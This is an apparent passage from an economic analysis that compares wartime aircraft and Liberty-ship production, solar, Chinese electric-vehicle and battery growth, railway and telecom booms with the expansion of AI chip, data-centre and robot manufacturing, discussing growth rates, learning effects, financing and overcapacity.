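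An experienced company could move much faster. North American Aviation opened a new plant in Dallas to make a training plane it already built in California. The plant delivered no aircraft in 1940, 711 in 1941 and 3,697 in 1942. TSMC's extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan is a similar case.

Forethought notes that people can put up very ambitious factories in less than a year when they try hard. During the war, some factory buildings took only about a month, but learning to make the product took longer. Ford's existing tools could do only about a tenth of the work on the aircraft engines it agreed to build, and the drawings it received for the B-24 were incomplete and inconsistent. Tesla similarly kept the building at Fremont but replaced most of the machinery.

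Car makers still mattered a great deal in engine production. Levenson reports that when employment in engine plants peaked, half the workers were under car company management. Engines suited these companies because they were small, needed in huge numbers and fairly stable in design. Aircraft companies went on assembling nearly all airframes, which had none of these features.

### Who paid

The American government financed most of this wartime expansion because banks hesitated to lend for plants that would have no customers after the war. It built the plants and let companies run them. By 1945 it owned about 90% of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity.

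The government also removed most of the manufacturers' risk. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) explains that most contracts covered the manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee for each aircraft. Spending on aircraft peaked at 10% of the country's pre-war GDP.

This solved the problem that Patel describes in the chip industry, where each supplier plans for a little less than its customer asks for. A wartime supplier didn't have to believe the forecast, because the government paid either way. The closest equivalent today is customers' offer to pay for SK Hynix's production lines, but that is a much weaker guarantee, since an AI company can go bankrupt and can't raise taxes.

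Money couldn't remove every delay, though. Fast cargo ships needed turbines, and the Maritime Commission said a lack of turbine factories held back production of the ships throughout 1942 and most of 1943. Even with the government's full support, expanding those factories took until the start of 1944, two years after Pearl Harbor.

Shipbuilders got around the shortage by using a worse engine. The Liberty ship, the standard emergency freighter, had an old-fashioned piston steam engine that many ordinary workshops could make. Yards delivered 2 Liberty ships in 1941, 542 in 1942 and 1,232 in 1943. This supports the view that people work around shortages, but the ships were slow, at under 11 knots, which made them easier for submarines to catch. Making AI chips in 7-nanometre fabs would be a similar compromise.

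### Why the hours per ship and plane fell

Employment in the aircraft industry rose from at most 100,000 in January 1940 to 2.1 million in late 1943. Levenson's figures for airframes allow a rough split between extra workers and higher productivity. Between January 1941 and May 1944,

growth in output (30 times) = growth in workers (6.6 times) × growth in weight per worker (4.6 times)

Shipyards also saved a lot of labour, though less than aircraft plants did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* compares nine yards that each delivered at least 100 Liberty ships. Each yard's first ten ships took an average of 1.07 million hours of work per ship, and ships 91 to 100 took 540,000. The hours needed per ship fell by about 15% each time a yard's total output doubled. The average time from laying the keel to delivery fell from 237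 days for each yard's first ship to 51 days for ships 91 to 100.

Economists long treated this as the best evidence for learning by doing, in which workers and managers get faster by repeating a task. Todd's forecast that robot costs will fall 20% with each doubling rests on the same idea. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went back to the records of Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, and found a different explanation.

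Calship eventually spent three times the amount approved for its building berths in early 1941. The extra money went on larger cranes, welding equipment and sheds for assembling sections in advance. Its early ships also took longer to build because the yard was still under construction. Perhaps half of the productivity gain in the whole Liberty ship programme came from getting past the first dozen or so ships. Quality fell because yards paid welders for speed, and more than a tenth of the ships developed fractures. Once Thompson had allowed for equipment, quality and a few smaller factors, learning by doing explained almost none of the gain.

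Evidence from one yard can't settle the question for every industry, but it weakens forecasts that assume costs will fall simply because production grows. On Thompson's account, robot makers would have to buy new machinery to achieve much of the cost reduction usually credited to learning. They also couldn't accept a similar drop in quality, because a robot that breaks after a month has little value.

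Ilzetzki found more room for real improvement in aircraft plants. The government gave orders to plants it expected to perform well, so orders and productivity would rise together even if one didn't cause the other. He therefore used changes in orders that came from changes in military strategy. When the military wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, for example, orders rose at every bomber plant, whether or not the government expected it to perform well.

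In the average plant, each extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent. The gains were 60–100% larger in plants already close to capacity. Those plants changed their production methods, subcontracted work and reduced worker absence. This is the best historical evidence that shortages themselves make producers more efficient.

By that estimate, a plant with 30% more orders became only about 10% more productive and had to find the rest of the increase elsewhere. TSMC's experience in 2026 looks similar. Even in a severe shortage, it probably got less than 11% more wafers out of its fabs than it had planned.

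### Solar panels

Solar manufacturing grew in peacetime, and for much longer than wartime industry did. Earth Policy Institute's *World Annual Photovoltaic Production, 1975-2007 (figure and table)* (2008) puts world output, measured by the power the panels can deliver in full sun, at 0.28 gigawatts in 2000, 1.8 in 2005 and 3.8 in 2007. Output rose to about 7 gigawatts in 2008 and 11 in 2009.

Solar cell output grew fastest in 2010, rising 2.2-fold to 27.4 gigawatts, according to PHOTON International's *Worldwide Solar Cell Production Growth Flattens but Still Gigantic in 2011* (2012). Another estimate for that year is 23.5 gigawatts. By either estimate, output grew about 1.7-fold a year between 2005 and 2010.

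Purified silicon was scarce for most of that period, and its price reached about $500 a kilogram in 2008. Solar makers still more than tripled their output between 2004 and 2007, partly by cutting thinner wafers and outbidding other buyers. New silicon plants then opened just as the financial crisis hit, and by the end of 2009 the silicon price had fallen by about 90%. The episode fits the view that shortages pass, but this one took several years to end, and the companies that had built plants at the top of the market suffered.

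The European Commission's *Status of Photovoltaics 2011* already described "huge manufacturing overcapacities". Solar panel output has grown about 20-fold since then. Overcapacity ruined many manufacturers, but the industry kept growing because cheaper panels attracted more buyers and governments kept supporting solar power.

Solar growth has now stopped, at least for a while. IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025) reports that factories produced 726 gigawatts but could have made 1,405, so about half of the capacity sat idle. Makers shipped about 706 gigawatts in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. PV Tech reports that SolarPower Europe, an industry association, expected fewer installations in 2026 than in 2025, and that low prices had made production unprofitable for many leading companies in China.

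### Electric cars and batteries in China

China's industry association counts fully electric cars and plug-in hybrids together. Chinese factories made 1.2 million of them in 2019, 1.4 million in 2020, 3.5 million in 2021, 7.1 million in 2022, 9.6 million in 2023 and 12.9 million in 2024. Production grew about 1.6-fold a year over those five years, and fastest in 2021, when it grew 2.6-fold.

Growth had been even faster when the industry was tiny. Output rose from about 18,000 vehicles in 2013 to 1.27 million in 2018. That is 2.3-fold a year, as fast as American aircraft production grew during the war. Heavy subsidies helped in both periods.

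Much of the later growth used factories, suppliers and workers that China already had. Between 2019 and 2024, annual output of plug-in vehicles rose by 11.6 million, but output of all vehicles rose by about 5.6 million, so roughly half of the increase replaced petrol and diesel vehicles. Output of AI chips has grown in the same way, using wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones. This kind of growth slows as the new product takes up more of the market, and growth in Chinese plug-in vehicles had slowed to 34% by 2024.

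Battery makers could make less use of older factories, but the capacity of batteries fitted in new vehicles in China still grew from 62 gigawatt-hours in 2019 to 548 in 2024. That is an average of 1.5-fold a year, with 2.4-fold growth in 2021. Lithium then ran short, and its price in China rose about tenfold between early 2021 and late 2022. The price then fell by more than four fifths in little over a year as new mines opened and car makers used up their stocks. Vehicle output kept growing during both the rise and the fall.

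### The cases side by side

The table shows the change in yearly output for each case. AI's growth is too recent for five-year figures covering all chip designers, so the AI rows use the longest period available.

| Case | Output at start and end | Fastest year | Average growth per year | What ended the growth | Use of existing plants and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, 1939–44 | 2,000 to 95,272 planes | 3.2 times | 2.2 times | The military had enough planes | Moderate. Car makers built many engines, but in mostly new plants |
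| US merchant ships, 1939–44 | 0.34 to 16.3 million tons | 7.0 times | 2.2 times | Losses replaced, yards switched to military ships | Low. Most yards and workers were new |
| Solar panels, 2005–10 | 1.8 to 23.5–27.4 GW | 2.2 times | 1.7 times | Overcapacity slowed growth after 2011 | Low |
| Plug-in vehicles in China, 2019–24 | 1.2 to 12.9 million | 2.6 times | 1.6 times | Slowing as they fill the car market | High |
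| Vehicle batteries in China, 2019–24 | 62 to 548 GWh | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | Still growing | Low |
| AI chips by computing power, 2022–25 | About 38-fold increase | 6 times | 3.3 times | Still growing | High. Wafers came from other products |
| Nvidia AI chips by number, 2023–25 | 0.40 to 1.03 million a quarter | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | Still growing | High |
| Leading-edge wafers, 2024–25 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 1.3–1.5 times | 1.3–1.5 times | Still growing | Moderate. TSMC is converting some older lines |

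AI computing power has grown faster than anything else in the table, but it includes improvements in chip design, which make it hard to compare with a simple count of planes or cars. The number of Nvidia chips has grown about as fast as the number of Chinese plug-in vehicles. Output of leading-edge wafers, the best measure of what the chip factories produce, is growing no faster than any of the five earlier cases did in their best years.

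Once chipmakers can divert no more wafers from other products to AI, they would have to roughly double their output every year to keep AI computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, unless chip designs improved much faster than they have. Only the wartime industries sustained that growth in output for five years after mass production had begun, and they started from almost nothing. The 542 Liberty ships built in 1942 were a 271-fold increase because only two had been built in 1941. TSMC and its competitors, by contrast, already make millions of leading-edge wafers a year.

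The other industries also grew more slowly once they were large. Solar output grew only about 25% a year between 2010 and 2025, and growth in plug-in vehicles slowed to about a third a year once they approached half of the Chinese market. TSMC's plans imply growth of about a third in 2027, which is therefore fast for an industry that is already large.

### Railways and telecom networks

In some booms, companies built capacity before there were enough paying customers. British investors rushed into railway shares in the mid-1840s. The length of line opened each year rose from about 200 miles in 1844 to roughly 1,200 in 1848, or about 1.6-fold a year. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had lost around two thirds of their value by 1850, so the largest additions to the network came about three years after investors began to lose confidence.

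That delay should concern chipmakers, because fabs started in 2026 will reach full output around 2030, whatever has happened to demand by then. It also means a fall in AI spending might take years to affect chip supply.

In the late 1990s, many American telecom companies made a different mistake by planning for internet traffic to double every 100 days, which would be almost 13-fold growth a year. Traffic was doubling about once a year, which was still extraordinary but far too slow to fill the cables. Equipment makers also found ways to send many more signals down each fibre, so every new cable could carry more than its owners had planned for. By 2002 only about 3% of the long-distance fibre in the United States was in use, and companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing had gone bankrupt.

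The 3% figure overstates the waste, because most of the cost of a cable is digging the trench, and it made sense to lay spare fibres at the same time. But the losses were real, and equipment makers made them worse by lending to their own customers. Broadcom's promise to cover losses on Anthropic's chip debt carries a similar risk.

AI in 2026 differs from telecoms in 2000 in the direction of prices. The price of sending data was already falling steeply while telecom companies were still building, so they could have seen the glut in their own prices. Rents for AI chips have risen, even for old models, and there are few signs of chips standing idle for lack of customers. Rental prices are a better warning sign of a repeat than announcements of new data centres.

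### How much each boom cost and what it left behind

| Boom | Peak yearly spending | What stayed in use |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% of British GDP | Most of the lines, for generations |
| US wartime aircraft | 10% of pre-war US GDP (purchases of planes) | Few planes, some factories and airfields |
| US telecom networks, 1990s | About 1% of US GDP | The cables, often under new owners |
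| AI, 2026 | 1.8% of US GDP | Not yet known |

The railway figure is above the 2–5% range that Goldman Sachs gives for earlier technologies, so that range isn't a hard limit. The wartime figure shows that a rich economy can put a tenth of its output into one industry, but doing so took a world war, rationing and a rise in government purchases from 9% to 44% of GDP. Of the privately financed booms in the table, the British railways came closest to that share.

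Spending as a share of GDP is also a poor guide to whether investors will lose money. The telecom boom was the smallest of the four, but it ended in some of the largest bankruptcies in American history.

Sceptics and optimists often agree that the railways and cables were worth having, even though the people who paid for them did badly. AI would leave less behind. On the earlier assumptions about Alphabet's spending (65% on equipment that lasts six years, the rest on assets that last 20), six years after a boom ended

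value remaining = 0.35 × (1 − 6 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.25

so only about a quarter of the money spent in its final year would still be in usable assets, mostly buildings and power equipment. Fabs would hold their value better, since chipmakers use old production lines for decades.

Solar power falls somewhere in between. Its manufacturers are losing money, but most of the panels already installed will generate electricity for another 20 years or more. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (de l’Epine, Dominguèz and colleagues, 2026) puts the world's installed capacity at nearly 3,000 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

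### Which comparisons hold

Chip fabs have no close match among the famous cases. Solar cells also start as silicon wafers, but a newcomer can buy a complete solar production line from several suppliers, and nobody can buy a 2-nanometre fab this way. Ship turbine production and silicon purification are better guides. Both were specialised, took years to expand and limited output of a simpler product further down the supply chain. The turbine shortage ended after about two years with government backing, and the silicon shortage took somewhat longer to end without it. EUV tools are harder to make than turbines or purification plants, so these durations are more likely to be a minimum than an average for an EUV shortage.

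Data centres are built in much the same way as Liberty ships were. Builders repeat a standard design at many sites, assemble large sections in advance and need huge numbers of electricians for data centres, or welders for ships. Construction times are similar too. Calship delivered its first ship 13 months after work began on the empty site, while Colossus 2 took eight months to run its first chips and New Carlisle took 16. But wartime shipyards had advantages that data centres lack. The government could direct workers to the yards that needed them most, and few neighbours objected to a shipyard in 1942. Railways are a closer comparison for siting, because their builders also needed land and political permission.

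For robots, aircraft are the best comparison. A B-25 bomber had around 165,000 parts, not counting those in its engines and instruments. Its design kept changing while the factory was trying to build it, a problem Tesla also has with Optimus. Chinese electric cars show how much existing factories can help, but they have the same seats, windows and wheels as petrol cars. More importantly, buyers already wanted bombers and cars, whereas humanoid makers are still trying to build a robot that most factories would want.

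All these comparisons probably make fast growth look easier than it is, because people remember the expansions that succeeded. American utilities ordered about 250 nuclear reactors in the 20th century and cancelled almost half of them, and nobody uses that as a model for AI. Japan fell well short of its aircraft targets in the Second World War. Even American factories missed theirs, delivering 79% of the 60,000 aircraft that Roosevelt requested in January 1942 for that year and 68% of the 125,000 he requested for 1943.
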